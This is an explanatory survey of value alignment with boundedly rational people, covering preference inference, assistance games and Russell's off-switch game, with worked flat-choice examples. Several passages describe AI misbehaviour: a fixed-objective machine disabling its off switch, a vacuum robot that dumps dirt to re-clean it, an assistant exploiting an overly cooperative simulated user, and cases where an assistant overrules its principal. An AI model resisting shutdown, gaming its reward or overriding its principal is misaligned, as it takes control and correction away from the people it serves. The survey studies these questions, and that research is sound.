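# Value alignment when people are boundedly rational and have uncertain or unstated preferences

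## The problem: assisting people who err, are unsure, or cannot say what they want

Researchers roughly agree that value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in accordance with the values of the people it serves. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 articles and found that definitions varied widely, often lacked depth and were sometimes missing. It proposes defining value alignment as a continuing process between people and machines that includes managing the cognitive limits of both. Human limits cause difficulty because an assistant must work out what a person wants in order to serve her, and she may choose badly, change her mind, or be unable to say what she wants.

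The assistant is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person, called the principal. Economists use "principal" for someone such as an employer, who has to give an employee reasons to work in the employer's interest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that an assistant, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. If designers can build it that way, nobody needs to arrange wages or bonuses, and the remaining problem is largely one of information. The assistant does not know what the principal values, and she is an imperfect source of that information.

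### Utility, priors and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that reflects how much a person values it. A prior is the set of probabilities she holds before considering the evidence in question. Expected utility combines the two by averaging the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with her hands free is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

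If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it at home. An assistant that knows only how she ranks the outcomes therefore cannot advise her. It also needs to know how much better she finds one than another, and how likely she thinks rain is.

### Bounded rationality

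Maximising expected utility takes a great deal of knowledge and calculation, as the economist Herbert Simon explained in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). A person must assign a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes without gaps, and either know what each act will lead to or have definite probabilities for it. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or can do, these computations in complex choices. He wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser of limited knowledge and ability. The term "bounded rationality" came two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. It means choosing with limited time, attention, computation and information, and therefore with errors.

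Simon describes a chooser who sets a level that would satisfy her, examines options as they turn up, and takes the first that reaches it rather than looking for the best. One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, so she may sell for $16,000 without learning that someone else would have paid $25,000. She raises her level if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. An observer who inferred from the sale that she had chosen the best available price would be wrong, even though she did nothing foolish.

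Some departures from the theory are sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Since thinking takes time and effort, she may be right not to do it. An assistant that can do the computation more easily can sometimes do it for her.

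### Five shortfalls

An assistant has to deal with five different problems, which should not all be treated as "irrationality". A principal may choose badly by her own standards. She may be unsure what she values. She may have preferences that she has not stated or cannot state. She may not know her own beliefs, and she may not have thought of a possibility that matters.

A chess player who blunders away her queen knows that she wants to win, but has chosen a bad move for that goal. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways, and that the selective search good players use examines fewer than a hundred of these lines. Such a search will miss things. An assistant that knows her goal can help by checking the move before she makes it, whereas asking about her values would waste her time. The assistant must also recognize the blunder as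 a mistake and not infer that she wanted to lose her queen.

A person who is unsure what she values poses a different problem, because she has no settled answer for the assistant to recover. In Simon's example, a person does not know how well she likes cheese until she has eaten some. An early draft of *Preference Discovery* describes a shopper who wrongly expects to dislike celeriac and might never have eaten it if nobody had induced her to try it. The draft separates learning about one's circumstances from learning about one's tastes. A tenant can be unsure how loud a street is and also how much the noise would bother her, and a noise meter helps only with the first question. The theory in the published version of *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) is that people learn some of their tastes through experience and never learn others, because trying something new has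 a cost.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) proved that these two kinds of principal need different help. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", whose average payouts the player does not know. In the paper's version, the principal asks for an arm, the assistant decides which arm to pull, and only the principal sees what it pays. Suppose first that the principal knows her tastes and sometimes asks for the wrong arm, but asks for the best arm more often than any other. The assistant can then pull whichever arm she has asked for most, and its total expected loss stays finite however long the game goes on.

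Suppose instead that she is still learning, and always asks for the arm that has given the best results so far. With the same rule, the pair can settle permanently on an inferior arm. A few unlucky early pulls put her off the better arm, the assistant copies her habit, and she never sees the evidence that would change her mind. In the model, the assistant can prevent this by trying every arm again from time to time, but less and less often, so that she finds out what she likes. Chan and colleagues give the everyday example of a person trying out ways to arrange her desk. An assistant that assumes her most frequent arrangement is her favourite will misjudge her preferences, while one that understands she is experimenting can show her a layout that is better for her posture and that she would not have tried.

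Unstated preferences are ones the principal already has but has not expressed. She may ask a friend to book a restaurant without mentioning that she hates loud music, because it did not occur to her. Or she may know a good haircut when she sees one but be unable to describe it beforehand. Asking her would reveal the dislike of loud music, but questions help little with the haircut, and letting her choose from photographs works better. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) lists people's inability to fully articulate their preferences as one source of misalignment. It also cites earlier evidence that people differ considerably in this ability, and that this affects how well they do when an AI system decides for them. Articulating preferences may get harder as a decision involves more features. Experiments on stating preferences can help show whether asking or showing examples works better,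 but neither can draw out a taste the person has not yet formed.

A person can also know her values and not know her beliefs. With the umbrella utilities of 5, 0 and 10, taking the umbrella and leaving it are equally good when the chance of rain is exactly one half. A walker who feels uneasy about the clouds, but cannot say whether she thinks rain is 40 or 60 per cent likely, cannot tell which act her own values favour. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) makes the general point that a person seems to need access to her own probabilities, as well as her own utilities, to use decision theory as advice. Talking more about how much she hates getting wet will not help this walker. A forecast might help, but its probability is the forecaster's. The assistant then has to decide whether to act on its own probabilities, the ones she states, or the ones she would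 hold after thinking it over.

The remaining shortfall is unawareness, which means not having conceived of a possibility at all. Someone comparing careers might weigh pay, hours and prestige without ever thinking about what the work might do to her health. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision without more evidence or reflection. Unawareness in this sense includes both absent-mindedness and the failure to consider things that nobody at the time had the science to consider, such as the greenhouse effect when early industrialists built their factories.

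### Uncertainty and unawareness

People easily mistake unawareness for a strong form of uncertainty. Steele and Stefánsson show the difference with a conservationist who wants to be rid of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, and considers releasing a moth that may eat it. She thinks it 0.9 likely that the moth will eat the cactus and 0.1 likely that it will not. That is uncertainty: both possibilities are on her list, and their probabilities add up to one. She has not thought of the moth eating native plants and becoming a pest itself. (In Australia in the 1920s the moth did clear the cactus. Some other species brought in there to control pests turned out worse.)

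If she had given the possibility involving the native plants a probability of one in a thousand, it would enter her calculation, and evidence could raise it. But she has assigned it no probability, having divided all of her probability among the possibilities she knows. However long she watches the moth and the cactus, no rule for updating those probabilities will add a new possibility to the list. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* says that classical Bayesian decision theory "leaves no room for awareness growth", which means coming to conceive of a possibility that was missing before. Simon had complained in 1955 that the classical scheme could not accommodate unanticipated consequences.

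Somebody therefore has to raise the possibility, and the conservationist then has to redo probabilities she thought were settled. She can prepare for this to some extent. People know that new technologies tend to have unforeseen effects, so they can expect to discover new possibilities without being able to say what those will be. An assistant may be able to raise the missing possibility, but it overlooks some too. If it holds probabilities over what its principal might value, and the principal's real concern is not among the candidates, it has the same problem as the conservationist.

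### Maya and the two flats

Maya asks an assistant to choose between two flats for her. Flat A is near her work, and flat B is quiet. If she cares more about closeness, A is better by 2 units of utility. If she cares more about quiet, B is better by 2. The assistant does not know which she cares about more, and its prior is 50–50.

These probabilities are the assistant's, not Maya's. Value uncertainty means that the assistant holds probabilities over what the principal values, instead of one fixed objective. Maya may still know exactly what she wants. If she does but hasn't said so, the assistant can find out by asking one question. If she has never lived on a busy street, she can only guess at the answer, and a night in flat A would be more informative. If she chooses B after misreading the commuting time, her choice is weak evidence that she values quiet. And if damp would make her miserable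 but neither she nor the assistant has thought of it, evidence about whether she prefers closeness or quiet won't reveal it.

These cases can look alike from the outside, and incomplete preferences can also look like error, though they are not one of the five shortfalls. If Maya has incomplete preferences, there are some pairs of options that she neither ranks nor considers equally good. Simon mentions a person who compares two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige but has no common measure for them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that such a person will look boundedly rational to the assistant if she is forced to choose. If asked twice, she may pick A once and B once, as a careless person would. The human preference data that companies use to train language models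 usually come from this kind of question, in which people must pick one of two answers and cannot say that they can't compare them.

### Four views and three questions

Researchers have proposed four broad answers to what the assistant should do. The first is to infer the principal's preferences from her behaviour using a model of how she errs, usually a noisy-choice model, in which she chooses better options more often but not always. The second, which Russell defends, is to keep the assistant uncertain about her values so that it has a reason to defer to her, that is, to let her approve or stop an action before it acts. The third, the open-minded view, is that when the assistant becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects further, it should replace its prior with the one it now thinks it should have started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* gives as one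 reason that priors may be arbitrary, or may come from principles an agent would reject on reflection. The fourth is to stop using present preferences as the target, partly because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, a standard of satisfying expressed preferences does not distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want.

These views differ on what an assistant can infer from behaviour, how well people convey what they want, and when trust is justified. Maya's last three flats were all near her office. She may value living close to work, or she may have started each search there and taken the first acceptable flat. Anyone who defends inferring preferences from behaviour has to say what further evidence would distinguish these explanations.

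How well people convey what they want is separate from how well they choose. Chan and colleagues consider a player who stays with an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss. She plays poorly on her own because she never stops wasting a fixed share of her pulls. But when each pull can only win or lose, the assistant can infer the exact result of her last pull from her next request, and with the right assistant the pair can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly. A more skilful player whose requests reveal less may be harder to help.

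An assistant and the person it helps must each decide how far to trust the other's judgement. In the standard model of deference, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, an assistant has less reason to defer when it is very sure what the principal wants and knows she is irrational. The assistant may then be right to overrule her, or its confidence may rest on a bad model of her mistakes. Maya has to judge the assistant's choice of flat with the same limited time and knowledge that led her to ask for help.

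## First view: infer preferences through a model of human error

On the first view, an assistant should treat a person's behaviour as evidence about their values and interpret it with a model of how people choose. People reveal a lot about what they want before anyone asks them, for example when they choose a flat, turn down a job, correct a helper who has misunderstood, or line up their shoes at the door.

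One argument for this view is that the alternative, writing down what the person wants, easily goes wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and earns the most by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Another argument is that behaviour is plentiful and can reflect preferences a person has never put into words. If Maya has twice moved her desk away from the street, an assistant has some evidence that she dislikes noise, even if she has never mentioned it.

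One objection to inferring preferences from choices is that people make mistakes. Defenders of the view answer that mistakes follow patterns, and that an assistant can correct for a pattern it knows, just as someone who knows that a thermometer always reads two degrees too high can subtract two degrees. The dispute is mostly over whether anyone knows enough about the patterns in human error.

### The noisy-choice model

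Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual name for inferring a person's utility function from her behaviour. Most versions use the noisy-choice model, which gives the probability that she picks option x as:

P(x) = exp(β × U(x)) / Σ exp(β × U(y))

Here U(x) is the utility of option x, and the sum runs over every option y she could have chosen. The parameter β measures how reliable her choices are. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. Researchers often call a person who fits the formula "Boltzmann-rational".

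Suppose Maya chooses flat A. The better flat for her has a utility of 2, the worse one has a utility of 0, and β is 1. If she cares more about closeness, she picks A with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. If she cares more about quiet, the probability is about 0.12. The assistant started at 50–50, so by Bayes' rule its credence that closeness matters more to her rises to about 0.88. If β is 0.1, the two probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45, and the same choice raises the credence only to about 0.55.

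Three such choices would raise the assistant's credence to 0.998 if β is 1, and to 0.65 if β is 0.1. But these figures are right only if Maya's options included a quiet flat each time. If she only looked at flats near her office, her choices fit both hypotheses equally well and the credence should stay at 0.50. An assistant that was wrong about her options could become almost certain of her preference without any evidence for it.

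Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula from the weak assumption that a chooser, on average, gets within some fixed distance of the best available result. Of all the patterns of choice that meet this condition, the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which is the one that assumes least about anything else. A person who settles for less has a lower β. This resembles Simon's house seller, who accepts a good enough offer, but the formula describes only how often she falls short and leaves out how she searches.

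### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant only watches the person act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently while someone watches is a poor way to teach them to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a two-player game that researchers now usually call an assistance game.

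The game has two players, the principal and the assistant. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. It also has a utility function that depends on a parameter, θ, which represents what the principal values. At the start, nature draws θ from a prior that both players know, but only the principal sees the result. In each round, both players see the state, act, and observe each other's action. Both then receive the same reward, calculated from the principal's utility function. If she wants coffee, the assistant learns to help her get coffee rather than to get coffee for itself.

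Teaching emerges because the principal gains when the assistant knows more. In one example, she first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples. An assistant that expects her to act as if alone would infer that θ is below a half and make 90 more staples, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the assistant makes 50 of each and the total is 51. By the same arithmetic, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach well over ones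 that do the task best.

The assistant also has a reason to ask questions, since it gets more reward when it knows θ, so designers don't have to program curiosity separately. The paper also proves that the best pair of strategies needs no information about the past beyond the current state and the assistant's probabilities for θ. This turns the game into a planning problem for one decision-maker with hidden information, which is still hard but much easier than a general game of this kind.

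In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn utility functions per condition, demonstrations designed to teach gave the assistant a better estimate of the utility function than expert demonstrations did. The assistant learned best when it assumed an intermediate level of reliability. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and when it assumed perfection, too many utility functions predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

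An assistant can go further and assume that the principal is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example of how an assistant can fail without this assumption. A person wants to build one of two shapes from blocks, and can put the next block on top or at the side. Only the side is right for the first shape, while either place works for the second. The assistant initially gives the first shape a probability of 1/4. Suppose she wants the first shape and puts the block at the side. An assistant that assumes she builds without error, but as if she were alone, raises the probability only to 0.4, because someone building the second shape would choose the side half the time. It then completes the wrong shape, and no move available to her would have prevented this. An assistant that expects teaching infers that she wants the first shape, because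 she would have put the block on top to signal the second. The paper includes a proof that, for a class of games in which each goal can have its own distinguishing action, this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step.

An assistant that looks for lessons in a person's actions may see them where there are none. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, whenever the players share a payoff, a literal-minded assistant with a teaching principal does better than an assistant that expects teaching with a principal who is not teaching. Similarly, according to the abstract of the dissertation *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, pairs who treat actions purely as a code can do arbitrarily badly if the assistant decodes by a different rule from the one the person uses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that looking for lessons makes an assistant more responsive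 to a person's actions even when its model of her is inaccurate, but their reply concerns her control over the outcome rather than how well the pair does, which is the subject of the theorem. Much depends on whether she knows that the assistant is learning from her, and Maya was not signalling to anybody when she viewed flats alone last year.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses the coordination problem with efficient algorithms that let both sides learn near-optimal strategies over repeated play, without a central planner. For this to work, a real principal would have to learn roughly as the algorithm prescribes.

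### Reading other behaviour as choice

Choosing between two flats is an unusually clear example of a choice. Jeon and colleagues extend the noisy-choice formula to behaviour that does not look like a choice. To use the formula this way, the assistant needs to work out what else the person could have done, and what each alternative would have meant for how the assistant should act.

| What the person does | What she could have done | What the assistant can infer |
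|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two plans | Picked the other | She prefers the plan she picked |
| Switches the assistant off | Let it carry on | Stopping was better than the rest of its plan |
| Says "Do not go into the water" | Given another instruction | She wants it to go somewhere, by a dry route |
| Scolds it | Praised it | It did worse than she expected |
| Has left a carpet untrodden | Walked across it | She would rather keep people off the carpet |

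The instruction about the water shows why the alternatives matter. An assistant could obey it to the letter by standing still, but a person who wanted the assistant to stand still would have said so.

If the pieces of evidence are independent given her utility function, the assistant can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. The weak point is that the assistant usually has to guess the list of alternatives. For example, it may infer from a pristine carpet that she avoids walking on it, when the carpet only arrived yesterday.

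### Temptation and false beliefs

Random noise describes many human errors poorly. A person who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake repeatedly, and a noisy-choice model will infer that she likes smoking. It may even predict her next cigarette very well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to argue that an assistant should model systematic errors explicitly.

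They consider false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a kind of inconsistency over time. In a simple version, a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she must wait. She then prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, since 110 / 2 is only 55. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, she prefers the $110, since 110 / 32 is more than 100 / 31, but on the thirtieth day she switches to the $100.

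Some people foresee this and others don't. In the paper's example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. Up close, she finds the doughnuts too tempting and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Neither route makes much sense for someone who plans well and simply prefers one of the two places.

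The algorithm infers a person's preferences from such paths. It starts with many possible people who differ in their utilities, beliefs, degree of discounting, foresight and noise. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed path, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. One test used three trips by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one, by the long route, at the café. The algorithm assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

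Evans and colleagues then gave the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent said the traveller preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split. Other experiments supported the general approach more clearly. When 120 people already knew that the traveller liked the café and that her beliefs were accurate, they rated temptation as the best explanation of paths like Alice's and Beth's. People without this background more often mentioned false beliefs (perhaps she didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop) or a plain preference for one shop over another.

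So the algorithm's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but that doesn't make them correct, and there was no real Alice whose preferences could be used to check them. The model also takes her undiscounted utilities to be her true preferences, so it counts giving in to temptation as an error by definition. In an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute party. This could be a bias, or she could value living for the moment. Evans thinks such questions are difficult or even impossible to answer in general from behaviour alone.

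A person may also still be learning while the assistant watches. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the principal knows θ from the start, which is untrue of someone still finding out which arm of a slot machine pays best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a person learn to act well. It considers people whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero, and people whose behaviour approaches the noisy-choice formula. In each setting, it proves either guarantees for some methods of inference or that no guarantee is possible.

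### Limited planning

The noisy-choice formula also ignores how hard it is to find out how good an option is. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the option's value. A traveller who prefers an orange star to a blue one may walk to the blue star when the way to the orange one is complicated. The value of reaching each star has not changed, so the formula can't explain the switch.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) models a person's effort instead of her reliability. It assumes that she runs a search she could stop at any point, such as looking some number of moves ahead, and it uses her behaviour to infer her inference budget, which is how long she let the search run. Because each step of the search builds on the last, the method can test every budget up to some maximum in the time it takes to run the longest search.

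The first test used simulated travellers in a maze, who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method inferred these limits almost perfectly and correctly predicted 44 per cent of moves, compared with 20 per cent for a noisy-choice model. The test favoured the method because the travellers had been built to fit it.

Human data gave smaller gains. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the two approaches were about equally accurate. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves when it took players' ratings into account, and a rival model that varied how much players relied on search rather than habit predicted 43.77 per cent. The estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as one would expect if they measured thinking. An assistant with such an estimate could offer a hint at the point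 where a person's search is likely to stop. But everyone in the chess data wanted to win, so that experiment does not show that the method can infer an unknown goal.

### What a right or wrong error model does

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an assistant can often infer preferences more easily from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, provided that it knows the bias. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's utility function to check the answer. The simulated biases included short-sightedness, over-optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control. In small artificial decision problems, every kind of bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that made preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

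In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic much the same way whether or not she cared about speed. A driver who planned three steps ahead started to overtake rashly if she cared a lot about speed, and merged otherwise. An assistant watching the far-sighted driver therefore learned almost nothing about how much she cared about speed, while one watching the short-sighted driver gained about half the information it lacked.

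Random errors can also help the assistant infer preferences. A perfectly rational Maya picks flat A whether she prefers it by 2 units or by 0.2. If β is 1, she picks it 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 55 per cent in the second, so the assistant can use how often she errs to infer how strongly she prefers A. But it has to know β, because a preference of 2 units with a β of 0.1 also produces 55 per cent.

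An assistant that wrongly assumed noisy choice could infer preferences so badly that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she has not noticed a larger one further off. An assistant that assumes noisy choice treats her as having compared the two, so it infers that the small one must be worth nearly as much to her. Chan and colleagues also found that a roughly correct model often suffices. An assistant that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength frequently did much better than one that assumed noise. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming none.

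These results support richer error models, but all the people in them were simulated, and each had only one bias at a time. Real people have several, some of which psychologists may not have identified. A good error model also doesn't make up for a missing value. According to the dissertation's abstract, an assistant can go on making wrong choices indefinitely if its model of a person's preferences leaves out something she cares about. This could happen to Maya if damp were not on the assistant's list.

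### AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were few goals, usually fewer than 20. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It is set in a version of the video game Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The principal wants to build a particular house and can see its plan. The assistant can't see the plan, but it can watch her and add or remove blocks. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one.

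A standard trial-and-error learning algorithm failed at this because most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding how to act. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant placed about 27 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of the standard algorithm placed 7 per cent.

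The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared their progress with that of eight models. After three minutes, the people had finished 25 per cent of a house. A model close to the noisy-choice formula had finished 79 per cent, and one that imitated the recordings had finished 9 per cent. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and reached 26 per cent. Assistants trained with the near-rational models performed worst. This counts against using the noisy-choice formula to describe how people behave in long tasks, but it favours the broader idea of learning through a realistic model of the person.

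Sixteen people then built houses under four conditions, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would remove others like them. But the experimenters had given each participant a house to build and displayed its plan on the screen, so the assistant had to work out a goal that the participant knew exactly. That is much easier than helping someone who is unsure what sort of house she wants.

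### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the moves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to language models without further training. Its system, REVOIR, prompts a language model to propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

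If the assistant thinks Maya is equally likely to prefer either flat, choosing one for her has an expected utility of 1. Asking her first raises it to 2 if she answers truthfully, so the question is worth up to 1 unit of her trouble. After she has chosen A once, an assistant that assumes a β of 1 can expect 1.76 without asking, so the question is worth only 0.24. If it assumes a β of 0.1, the question is still worth 0.90. An assistant that overestimates how reliable people's choices are will therefore ask too few questions.

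On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and asked fewer questions as they reasoned for longer.

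The users in these tests were simulated by language models, and a simulated user can be a bad model of a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an assistant trained with an overly cooperative simulated user, who disclosed the next part of its hidden goal whenever the assistant asked whether there was anything else to add. The assistant learned to keep asking this, which failed in harder cases that called for precise questions. Training with a stricter simulated user fixed the problem. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one assistant with patient simulated users and another with users who may stop answering at any time. The hypothesis is that the second assistant will learn to ask the most valuable questions first.

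Language models do not reliably infer goals from behaviour on their own. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families a person's plan for stacking blocks and only some of her goals. On average, the models identified well under half of the hidden goals, and none of them asked a question. These are open models, so stronger systems may do better.

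Some researchers would rather avoid inferring preferences. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the text that is easy to predict, such as boilerplate, and to leave the important design decisions to the programmer, so the assistant never has to guess what the program is for. That works when a task has a routine part to take over, but Maya has asked the assistant to choose between flats, which it can't do without some idea of what she wants.

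## Second view: keep the assistant uncertain so that it defers

After an assistant has inferred what it can from Maya's behaviour, it will usually still be uncertain about what she wants. On the second view, designers should preserve that uncertainty and use it. An uncertain assistant has a reason to let her check its plans, and no reason to stop her from switching it off.

Russell proposed three principles for building such a system. As Benavoli and colleagues list them, the assistant's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The usual alternative is a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee. In Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine with that objective has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody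 gave it a survival instinct.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this reasoning into a small assistance game. The assistant has a plan that is worth U to the principal. She knows U, but the assistant has only probabilities for it. The assistant can carry out the plan at once, without giving her a chance to intervene. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

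Suppose she never makes a mistake. She allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Acting at once yields U, even when U is negative, and switching off always yields 0. Waiting therefore never does worse than either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the expected value under the assistant's probabilities. If the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

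Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, all values equally likely. Booking outright has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is already 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, and asking is only slightly better than booking outright (40.5 compared with 40).

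Uncertainty about an objective usually doesn't change what a machine does. If the machine can't learn more about the objective, it behaves exactly as if it had been given the average of the possible objectives. The off switch is different because the principal's decision to press it is evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistant has no reason to wait for her decision if it treats a shutdown as a random event, like a lightning strike. Waiting would then give it a mixture of U and 0, and it could do at least as well by picking the better of the two itself.

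Designers also can't make the assistant as uncertain as they like, because it has to know enough to choose a sensible plan to show the principal. In a version of the game where the assistant received a noisy hint about the principal's preferences, the pair did best when the assistant was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the payoff, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

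### When the person can be wrong

The case for deferring to a person depends on that person's judgement as well as the assistant's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

Suppose the assistant could sign the lease on flat A for Maya today. The flat is worth 2 to her with probability p and −2 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks her, she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the flat is good or bad for her.

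| What the assistant does | Expected value to Maya |
|---|---|
| Signs the lease | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 |
| Asks Maya | 2p(1 − e) − 2(1 − p)e = 2p − 2e |
| Does nothing | 0 |

Asking beats signing when e is less than 1 − p, the probability that signing would be a mistake, and beats doing nothing when e is less than p, the probability that doing nothing would be a mistake. The assistant should therefore ask whenever Maya is less likely to be wrong than it would be if it decided alone. If p is 0.9 and she errs 5 per cent of the time, asking is worth 1.7 and signing 1.6. If she errs 20 per cent of the time, asking is worth 1.4, so the assistant signs.

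The noisy-choice model gives a value for e. With a β of 1, Maya chooses wrongly about 12 per cent of the time when 2 units are at stake, so the assistant asks her when it is between 12 and 88 per cent sure that the flat suits her. With a β of 0.1, she chooses wrongly about 45 per cent of the time, so it asks only when it is between 45 and 55 per cent sure.

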